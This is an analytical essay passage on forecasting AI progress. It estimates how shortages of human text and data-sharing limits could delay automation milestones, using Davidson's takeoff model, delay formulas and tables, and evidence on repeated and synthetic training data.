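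Davidson expects the intelligence explosion itself to overcome data limits by producing a learning algorithm that needs few examples, so AI companies would not need millions of demonstrations of every job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. He thinks companies could reach human sample efficiency by improving training, teaching models to learn more from the material they are given while they work, generating practice material from a few real examples, or finding an entirely new approach. He is unsure that training from scratch will reach human efficiency, but expects some combination of these methods to succeed.

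Davidson's argument depends on the difference between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can train networks to play either game. The Transformer was developed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people also use the same learning ability to study string theory. Davidson infers that an algorithm developed on computer tasks will also work for physical and social ones. He therefore doesn't see the poor generalisation of trained models as an objection.

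The examples support part of Davidson's inference by showing that a general learning method can work in a new field when it has enough data there. AlphaZero could play as many games of Go as it needed, and developers trained Transformers for images on huge collections of pictures. But the inference also requires an algorithm that learns from few examples in one field to need few in a very different one. An algorithm can learn quickly because its built-in assumptions suit the field where its designers tested it, and those assumptions may not hold elsewhere.

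Human learning is better evidence, because people do learn unfamiliar subjects from little data. The comparison still somewhat favours Davidson, because people start a new job with decades of experience of the physical and social world, and most jobs were designed for human learners. There is also no clear trend in sample efficiency to extrapolate. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says it isn't clear that training has become much more sample efficient over the last few years, because developers have mainly widened and improved the data. Davidson agrees that the trend is unclear.

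Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI could automate AI research without becoming superintelligent at other things. For most jobs, he writes, the web contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. He also doubts that AIs doing research in a data centre could tell whether they were making progress. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

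Reed applies the same doubt to learning algorithms. Evolution tested human learning on a great variety of real problems, and he does not see how isolated AI researchers could choose between two algorithms without a similar variety. Davidson answers that the researchers could develop an algorithm on some computer tasks and test it on very different ones, such as a complex online game, specialist accounting software or an old government IT system, along with a few real-world tasks. This is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm transfers between kinds of computer work. Doing well across such large gaps would be good evidence, though not proof, that the algorithm will also do well on physical work.

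Reed's point about markets is harder to answer. He argues that no simulation can show in advance whether customers will want a product, because they reveal their preferences only when they choose. Even an excellent learning algorithm would have to wait for those choices. But people face the same limit, so the argument shows that AI would need to enter the economy to master such work, not that it would learn more slowly than people do.

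Self-driving cars, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also contrasted with AlphaZero, show how long the wait for real-world feedback can be. As Transformer reports, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that developers had used a similar method of repeated practice for driving, but that safety and practical limits restrict how quickly each round can inform the next. Davidson's side of the debate points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which suggests that an efficient learner would avoid most of this delay. Some delay would probably remain, because serious accidents are rare and even a car that learned in 20 hours would have to cover a great distance before anyone could be confident that it was safe. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about dangerous work.

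### Companies that keep their data

Davidson's larger doubt about the deployment phase is whether organisations would share their data at all. A company's private records may give it an advantage over its rivals, and an AI trained on those records could serve the rivals too. Suppliers of business AI already compete by promising never to train on their customers' data.

Davidson thinks developers could pay for the data, because AI trained on it could create far more value across the economy than the data's owners could. But the owners may not agree to sell, even at a price that benefits everyone. In his example, three companies that supply the sandwich industry earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company controls the scarce input and takes $4, leaving the two sellers with $1 between them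 instead of the $2 they earned before. A deal among all three is also unstable, because an equal share of $9 is $3 and any of them could get $4 by refusing to sell. Davidson is unsure how realistic this is.

Davidson puts more weight on exclusive arrangements, in which a developer trains an AI on one company's data for that company's use only. The company keeps its advantage and pays the developer. AI would learn more slowly because nobody would combine the records of different companies. These deals could fail because the company does not trust the developer, because employees resist their own replacement, or because the law restricts the use of customer records. Davidson thinks the legal obstacle is fairly weak, since companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, but he accepts that it could cause real delay in heavily regulated industries.

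He expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because once one company automates its work, its rivals have to follow. He therefore guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. His guess doesn't cover public hospitals, courts or government departments, which hold some of the most valuable records but have no rivals to force them to automate.

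## How many years the data assumption moves the forecast date

A forecaster who takes these shortages seriously can roughly estimate the delay in years by dividing the extra progress needed by the yearly rate of progress, as compute-centric forecasts do.

Suppose the largest training runs reach the data cap while a milestone still lies G orders of magnitude of effective compute away. Compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year and software by s. With enough data, the milestone is G/(c + s) years off. When data runs short, extra compute keeps only a share v of its usual value, between 0 and 1, so effective compute grows by cv + s a year. The delay is the difference between the two waits:

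delay = G/(cv + s) − G/(c + s)

If v is 1, the shortage does not delay the milestone. If v is 0, a run above the cap is no better than a run at the cap, and only better software brings the milestone closer. If AI reaches the milestone before training runs reach the cap, the delay is zero, however severe the shortage becomes later.

### The delay at past and current growth rates

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give historical rates of c = 0.6 and s = 0.4, and a median distance of 3.5 orders of magnitude between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%. Using that distance for G assumes that data runs short just as AI reaches 20%. AI then takes 3.5 years to reach 100% if extra compute keeps its full value, 5 years if it keeps half, and 8.75 years if it keeps none. If extra compute keeps none of its value and software growth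 also halves, because part of that growth came from better data, AI takes 17.5 years.

The table repeats the calculation for a milestone only one order of magnitude past the cap, and for the current rates in Epoch AI's estimates, about 0.7 for compute and 1.0 for software. The values of G and v are illustrative assumptions, so none of these figures is a forecast.

| Beyond the data cap | Past rates, G = 3.5 | Past rates, G = 1 | Current rates, G = 3.5 | Current rates, G = 1 |
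|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps its full value (v = 1) | 3.5 years | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Compute keeps half its value (v = 0.5) | 5.0 (delay 1.5) | 1.4 (0.4) | 2.6 (0.5) | 0.7 (0.2) |
| Compute keeps no value (v = 0) | 8.75 (5.25) | 2.5 (1.5) | 3.5 (1.4) | 1.0 (0.4) |
| No value, and software growth halves | 17.5 (14.0) | 5.0 (4.0) | 7.0 (4.9) | 2.0 (1.4) |

The same shortage adds a much shorter delay at current rates because software now accounts for more of the growth. At v = 0 the wait is multiplied by (c + s)/s, which is 2.5 at Davidson's rates and 1.7 at current ones.

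This makes the software rate the most important number in the calculation, and it is also the least certain. Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. With G = 3.5 and v = 0, the delay is about eight years at the low end and seven months at the high end. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated software progress from METR's time horizons instead and got about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. Their central figure gives a delay of 3.6 years. They advise caution because part of the estimate rests on only two families of models.

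If extra compute has no value past the cap, software progress has to make up the shortfall, so a cap ten times lower delays the milestone by a further 1/s years, where s is the software rate in orders of magnitude per year. That delay is 2.5 years at Davidson's rate and one year at the current rate. The largest useful run grows with the square of the stock of text, so overestimating that stock tenfold makes the forecast date five years too early at Davidson's rate and two years too early at the current rate.

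### Effects outside the formula

The formula keeps software growth constant, but AI that does part of the research would speed it up. For the period in which AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, Davidson guessed that growth in spending on compute would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, while the contribution of cheaper chips would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and that of better algorithms from 0.4 to 0.8. At these new rates (c = 0.5 for compute and s = 0.8 for software), the forecast date is delayed by 1.7 years instead of 5.25 if extra compute adds no value.

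That is too optimistic, because it gives the forecaster the faster software from the first day. AI has to become more capable before it speeds up research, and the shortage delays that as well. A slightly better version lets the software rate rise by k for every order of magnitude that effective compute gains:

time = (1/k) × ln(1 + kG/(cv + s))

With Davidson's historical rates and k = 0.2, the software rate rises from 0.4 to 1.1 over the 3.5 orders of magnitude, which take 2.7 years to cover, close to his own answer. At v = 0 they take 5.1 years, so the delay is about 2.4 years, less than half of what the simple formula gives. This assumes that AI researchers don't run short of data themselves, which would reduce k.

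Developers can also move money away from pre-training when it stops yielding good returns. Davidson gives 2025 as an example in a 2026 essay for Forethought. He thinks progress that year was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. A forecaster can account for this by setting v to the value of extra compute in its best remaining use. A shortage of text might bring v close to 0 for pre-training but leave it well above 0 for the company as a whole.

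Spending the compute on more experiments would not replace much of the loss. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a company's research compute. Moving all of it to experiments would increase experiment compute by a ninth. In their model, this eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient, a one-time gain worth about two weeks of progress at Davidson's historical pace. To keep v high, the compute has to go into something that teaches the model more, such as generating synthetic data or training in RL environments.

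Finally, compute growth may slow for reasons unrelated to data. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, companies could keep enlarging training runs fivefold a year only by devoting a larger share of their compute to them, which Epoch AI expected to be possible for another year or two. It also estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because companies have to build data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. That would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

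A forecaster who has already allowed for slower compute growth should add less delay for a data shortage. If training compute grew 2.2-fold a year and software tenfold, 3.5 orders of magnitude would take 2.6 years instead of 2.1. If a data shortage then removed all the value of extra compute, the total would still be 3.5 years. The shortage would add 0.9 years rather than 1.4, because there would be less compute growth for it to offset.

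### Published tests of the other inputs

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, with its original settings, gave full automation around 2040. In early 2025 another forecaster reran it with Epoch AI's newer estimates, under which effective compute grew about 12-fold a year instead of about 2.5-fold. This change alone brought the date forward to late 2034. The same forecaster then cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, reasoning that AI could already do around 2.5% of AI research tasks, and the date moved to late 2028. After allowing for limits on spending, the forecaster settled on about 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that updated versions of Davidson's model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters.

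In the rerun's central scenario, the data limit did not delay full automation. The rerun's author thought data would limit training runs at about 10^30 FLOP and expected this to matter mainly after 2030, but the scenario reached full automation in 2027 or 2028. This result depends on full automation needing so little compute. With Davidson's original requirement of 10^36 FLOP, training runs would have hit the same limit long before full automation.

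Raising the compute requirement is a poor way to represent missing data in this model because it can lead the model to automate easy tasks sooner, and a lack of data on hard tasks is no reason to expect that. One critic raised the requirement for full automation a thousandfold while keeping the requirement for 20% of tasks fixed, which is roughly how a shortage of data on the hardest work would look. The model then automated the first 6% of tasks about 2.5 years sooner, and investment surged earlier. This happened because the code calculates the requirements for easy tasks from the gap between the requirements for 20% of tasks and for full automation.

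Whitfill and colleagues ran the most relevant test, on compute. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only as fast as companies increase the compute they spend on experiments. Because both time horizons and research compute had grown exponentially for years, these assumptions imply that their growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Including the growth in research staff reduces this slowdown slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

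The researchers then replaced the historical trend in OpenAI's compute with the company's own spending projections, which slow after about 2028. This moved the forecast for AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. The delays are longest for the hardest milestones because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown starts, just as a data cap does not delay a milestone that lies below it. The results also depend on steady returns to compute. When the researchers allowed returns to diminish, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

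These delays are longer than the simple formula would suggest because software progress slows along with hardware in the model. The model assumes that a software intelligence explosion can't happen, so it describes a world in which AI researchers can't make up for scarce chips.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains why such tests focus on growth rates. It extrapolates from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model, with a doubling every 218 days, and reaches month-long tasks after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the date would be seven months later, whereas if each doubling took 50% longer, it would be 2.4 years later. This comparison still holds, although the forecast dates are out of date. The trend implied a horizon of under three hours for frontier models by March 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours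 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

No forecaster appears to have lowered the supply of data in a model and published the new date. Lifland, whose adjustment comes closest, guesses that modelling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

The equations of Whitfill and colleagues could support such a test, because they treat training compute and experiment compute separately. A shortage of text reduces the value of larger training runs but doesn't stop a company from running experiments on the data it has. In outline,

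growth of time horizon ∝ growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experiment compute

where 0.95 is a ratio they take from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate and extra training compute loses all its value, growth falls to 0.95/1.95, or about 49% of its former rate. A complete data cap would then slow the trend about as much as halving the growth of all research compute. It would add about five years to the 4.8-year extrapolation from o1 if it applied from the start.

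Their measurements are weak evidence that fixed data reduces the value of compute. Meta trained the 8, 70 and 405 billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on the same text, so the largest model had far less data per parameter. Time horizons rose with compute but levelled off at the highest levels. When the researchers used the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to correct for the imbalance between data and parameters, a single straight line explained about 95% of the variation within each group of models, up from 91%. They suggest the fixed text as one possible explanation for the levelling off, but there are too few models to rule out others.

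### When a data limit speeds up takeoff

A data shortage almost always delays a timeline, but its effect on takeoff depends on when it starts and ends. Suppose that at Davidson's historical rates, AI that can do 20% of tasks is 2 orders of magnitude beyond the data cap and AI that can do all tasks is 5.5 beyond it. Suppose also that extra compute doesn't help during the shortage. The table counts years from when training runs reach the cap.

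| Case | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do all tasks | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 years |
| Shortage throughout | 5.0 | 13.75 | 8.75 years |
| Shortage only after AI reaches 20% | 2.0 | 10.75 | 8.75 years |
| Shortage that ends after four years | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 years |

In the last case, software alone adds 1.6 orders of magnitude during the four years, and AI falls just short of the 20% mark. Developers keep buying chips and accumulate another 2.4 orders of magnitude of compute that they can't use well. Once they solve the data problem, they can use all of it, which takes AI past the 20% mark at once and leaves only 1.5 orders of magnitude before full automation. Takeoff is less than half as long as it would have been without a shortage, and full automation arrives on its original date.

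The example makes the extreme assumption that developers keep buying chips at the same rate even while larger training runs bring no benefit. Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time and to check the returns after each increase, so a long data shortage would probably slow chip purchases. If compute grew half as fast during the four years, full automation would arrive 1.2 years late and takeoff would last 2.7 years. Developers would also need months to train at the new scale, and the solution to the data shortage might not work equally well for every kind of task.

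Forecasters have noticed this ambiguity but have not quantified it. In the online discussion *the ai explosion might never happen*, a participant who worked at OpenAI agreed that a data bottleneck would lengthen timelines, but said that takeoff might be slower or faster depending on how developers solved the problem. The participant expected data to slow progress only mildly near human level. The essay's author expected a larger effect, because human-made data becomes less useful as AI approaches that level. The author quotes Davidson's 80% interval for takeoff length, 0.8 to 12.5 years with a median of 2.9. All the takeoff lengths in the table fall within that interval, so a data assumption can move a forecast a long way and still stay within the uncertainty Davidson reported.

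Lifland moved his timeline later, partly because of data, but he raised the chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years to 60%, up from the model's 43%. His main reasons for the faster takeoff are that AI might also automate hardware research and the wider economy, and that researchers could shift to work that needs less compute. The longer takeoff that Reed described to Transformer matches the rows of the table where the shortage continues after AI has become useful.

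### Why the mean moves further than the median

When a forecaster is unsure whether data will run short, the size of the shift in the forecast date depends on whether the forecast reports a median or a mean. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 16 years if data is plentiful, so the median and the mean are both 8 years away. The forecaster gives a 70% chance of no delay, a 20% chance of a 5-year delay and a 10% chance of a 20-year delay, whatever the original date would have been. The median then moves to 10 years away and the mean to 11.

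The mean delay is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 years, so the mean moves to 11 years. To find the new median, the forecaster looks for the time t by which the chances of arrival add up to one half. The 20-year delay contributes nothing that early, which leaves

0.7 × t/16 + 0.2 × (t − 5)/16 = 0.5

and t is 10. The median moves by only 2 years. If the worst delay were 40 years instead of 20, the mean would move by 5 years and the median would still move by 2, because the median depends on how likely the long delay is but not on how long it lasts.

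The gap between the shift in the median and the shift in the mean is wider for a forecaster who is confident about everything except data. If the original forecast put the milestone within a one-year window, the same possible delays would move the median by less than three months and the mean by three years.

A small chance of a very long data shortage affects the late percentiles most. In the 16-year example, the 90th percentile moves from 14.4 years to 20.7. Lifland's adjustment, which was not only for data, followed a similar pattern, moving his median by about a year and a half and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A small chance of the decades-long wait described in *Slowdown After 2028* would lengthen the tail while leaving the median nearly unchanged.

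## Whether extra compute still pays when new human text runs short

The delay formula depends on v, the share of its usual value that extra compute keeps once the supply of fresh text stops growing. The delay tables use 1, 0.5 and 0 as possible values of v, and experiments now narrow the choice. A developer with no new text can train on the old text again, generate more text with a model, train by reinforcement learning (RL), or run the trained model for longer on each problem. The value of v depends on how well the best of these methods works.

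### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In one set of runs, they held compute and model size fixed and replaced fresh text with repeated text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a same-sized model trained for one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

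They fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates that training repeatedly on the same text is equivalent to training once on U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)) tokens of fresh text, where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, sixteen passes to about 10.5 times as much, and any number of passes to at most about 16 times as much. The paper reports meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and very little beyond.

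Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size they recorded how the loss falls as a model reads more fresh text once, then found where each repeated run sat on that curve. Suppose a model reads a billion tokens four times and ends with the same loss as a model that read 3.4 billion fresh tokens once. The three billion repeated tokens then did the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.8. In their experiments a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after a number of passes given by

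critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

That is about 5.5 passes at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

This rule gives a rough value for v. Suppose a developer has trained on all its text once, at 20 tokens per parameter, and then trains a model 5.5 times as large for 5.5 passes, which takes 30 times the compute. If each repeated token is worth half a fresh one, the larger model is in effect trained on 1 + 4.5/2 = 3.25 times the original text. Training it on that much fresh text would take about 18 times the original compute. The developer has therefore used 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute for the effect of 1.25, so v averages about 0.85.

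After that, v drops to zero for a developer who keeps the same training recipe. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted model reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, and more compute raises the loss however the developer divides it. Still, 1.5 orders of magnitude is about two years of growth at the current rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A milestone 3.5 orders of magnitude past the cap would arrive about two months late, rather than 17 months late if extra compute had no value from the start. At Davidson's slower historical rates, the delay is 2.1 years instead of 5.25.

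Villalobos and colleagues' effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes a gain of two to five times from repeating data, so a forecaster who caps training runs at that stock and then adds a gain from repetition would count it twice. Chai and Xiong's rule implies a similar gain of 3.25 times at 20 tokens per parameter and about 5.5 times at 300.

Both sets of experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and they found different limits. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their best loss from 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the one-pass optimum, using about 7,000 times the compute. Chai and Xiong attribute part of such disagreements to what each experiment holds fixed. If the text grows with the model, the best number of passes barely changes, but if the text stays the same, larger models can use fewer passes, from about 15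 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. Under a data cap, the text stays fixed while models grow, so the second, more pessimistic result is the relevant one.

### Better recipes for repeated text

Too much repetition raises loss because the model starts to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Developers can counter this, so *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* defines the problem as finding the lowest loss any training recipe can reach with fixed text and unlimited compute. Under that definition, v cannot fall below zero, because a developer can always leave extra compute unused.

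Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, report that v stays above zero with the right training recipe. They found that larger models trained on repeated text need much more weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They also combined the predictions of several models, called an ensemble. With both changes, the loss kept falling as compute grew on a fixed dataset, while results from earlier recipes got worse. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, they recommend an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters in total as the 250 billion that the Chinchilla rule gives. They tested their rule for setting weight decay and similar options at up to 16 times the compute they fitted it on, so the recommendation for quadrillions of parameters is a very long extrapolation.

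*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a large gain in data efficiency from the same idea. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat a standard run on 73 billion, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold improvement. Because the compute cap grows with the square of the data, the same gain at the frontier would raise the cap about 300-fold. But the experiment continued training a model that had already learned from other text, which is easier than starting from scratch. An ensemble also takes more compute to use, because every member has to process each question, so a company would probably have to train a single model to imitate it.

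Other researchers vary the examples so that later passes differ. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies ways of altering the input or the target token during training without changing the model itself. Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, which helped only when there was a lot of repetition. The order of the text mattered far more. Repeating one portion several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although the model had seen each token the same number of times. Their formula gives an ordinary increase of about 0.03 for 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter. Repeating text in a poor order could therefore make it look much scarcer than it is.

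### Having models write the text

Synthetic text adds to v only if it beats repeating existing text at equal compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about an extra training stage before ordinary pre-training, which it treats as an alternative to repeated passes once natural text runs out. Many tests of synthetic text use an easier comparison. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for example, mixes synthetic text with unfiltered Common Crawl pages, in shares of one third and two thirds. Rewriting an unfiltered page also cleans it up, so part of any gain in such a test comes from cleaning that frontier developers already do.

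Most experimenters ask a model to rewrite real documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the simplest method turns each document into a Wikipedia-style article. These articles average 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the originals. The researchers then train a 300-million-parameter model on two streams, one of real documents and one that combines real documents with the rewrites, mixed in a fixed proportion in every batch. The run lasts for a set number of passes over the real documents, and the synthetic stream repeats as needed.

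Mixtures of human and synthetic text usually do better than synthetic text alone. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports this for every rewriting prompt tested. Replacing half of a budget of high-quality web text with rewritten low-quality text also raised the model's benchmark score by 1.17 points to 12.99, about 10% more than with high-quality text alone. Rewriting could therefore add to the stock of usable text, since Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers throw away 60% to 90% of the deduplicated web. If it doubled the usable amount, the cap on compute would rise fourfold. Rewriting would help less with skills that the web does not cover, because a rewritten page contains only what the original page and the rewriting model already had.

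Too much synthetic text can hurt a model's performance. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tested several amounts in runs at a scale of 200 billion tokens. Adding more kept improving the model's predictions of held-out text, but its scores on most question-answering tests peaked at around 75 billion synthetic tokens. For runs five times as large, the researchers used 125 billion, having tried only zero, 125 and 250 billion. They concluded that real text should be repeated more because it is better, and that synthetic text helps once repeating real text stops helping.

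They also note, as an exception, that researchers who train a small model on the output of a stronger one typically find purely synthetic text much more efficient. A company behind the frontier can use this method, as can a leading company that wants a cheaper version of its best model. The developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to learn from, but it can have its own model think longer before writing. Epoch AI's rough estimate that synthetic data would double the compute a training run needs is based on this approach. A doubling is a one-time increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. It would leave v near 1 for later growth if the quality of the text kept up as models improved, but the experiments so far are too small to test that.

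### When model collapse appears

Model collapse, which Kannegieter feared AI-written text could cause, is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Random sampling explains much of this loss. Suppose a rare kind of passage makes up one in a million, and each new training set contains two million passages. The set then has two examples on average and a 14% chance of having none. A model that never sees the rare kind will probably not produce it, so later models will probably lack it too. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such miss is about 77%, though it is negligible for common kinds of passage.

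Collapse should not build up in this way if every generation also trains on the original human text, because the rare passages are then in the training data each time. The mixing experiments kept human text in the training set and showed diminishing returns rather than collapse. But they covered a single round of synthetic text, so they are only indirect evidence about ten rounds.

Old human text remains available when new text runs short, so model collapse is a poor reason to set v to zero. Collapse is a more serious risk for subjects with few human examples, and for events that people write about only after AI text has filled the web.

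### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Many people saw OpenAI's decisions in 2025 as evidence that scaling up pre-training was no longer worthwhile. A shortage of text could explain the drop in compute, but so could a shortage of chips or the discovery of a cheaper way to improve models.

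In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated how well GPT-4.5 should perform for its size by fitting a trend to eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its benchmark results matched or exceeded the trend. This doesn't show that OpenAI had plenty of text, because Meta trained the largest Llama 3 models on the same dataset, so the trend already describes bigger models trained on fixed text. It does show that scaling still improved performance under those conditions.

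Other large models are less encouraging. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the compute of GPT-4 without clearly beating rival models. Transformer makes a similar point about xAI's Grok 4, and quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who thinks xAI tried to make up for weaker algorithms with more compute. These comparisons are weak evidence about data, because companies also differ in their methods.

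Chips were scarce too. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step in the old pattern, would have taken at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, that even GPT-4.5 needed more compute than one cluster could supply. Scarce chips are a good explanation for the missing 10^27 run, but they do not explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already managed a run of GPT-4.5's size.

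Cheaper gains from post-training better explain why developers turned away from larger pre-training runs. Until late 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages that include RL. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods behind reasoning models then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using the new methods matches an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Smaller models are also cheaper to serve. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input text with GPT-4.5 as with GPT-4o, and ten times as much for output text.

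Data did play a part in post-training. Epoch AI believes that taking GPT-5's post-training further would have required either more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time to run, or data it did not have. The missing data was good RL tasks, which more web pages would not have supplied.

Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It probably would not have done this if it had found extra compute useless, although it did not say how much of the run was pre-training. The dip in 2025 seems to have happened mainly because OpenAI had cheaper ways to improve its models, and secondarily because chips were scarce. A shortage of text may have contributed by making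 further pre-training less attractive than RL, but no evidence points to it specifically.

### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct measure of pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models before post-training, measured on code from the company's own codebase that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

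In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures to confirm that pre-training never hit a limit.

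Compute barely grew during the slow period, so the slowdown isn't clear evidence of a data shortage. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4.5, which used more, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss therefore stayed flat while compute stayed flat and fell when compute rose, which is hard to reconcile with v near zero.

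The figures don't give a value for v, however. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much the score improves with each order of magnitude of compute. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't separate the two. The test also covers only code, so a developer can raise a model's score by training on a larger share of code. Code is also where a shortage of human text is easiest to overcome.

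The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the slow period may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer put 5% more text into each token, the loss per token would rise by about 0.045 with no change in the quality of the predictions, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely much on the exact sevenfold figure for the acceleration.

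### How far reinforcement learning can replace text

Epoch AI reports that, with the new methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. A tenfold increase in post-training compute (slightly more than two triplings) was therefore worth at least about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Such an increase took little extra compute while post-training was a hundredth of the total, but it takes more as post-training grows. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in post-training compute remains worth exactly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

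| Post-training compute (pre-training = 100) | Total compute | Increase over previous row | Implied v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | About 27 |
| 100 | 200 | 82% | About 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% | About 1.4 |

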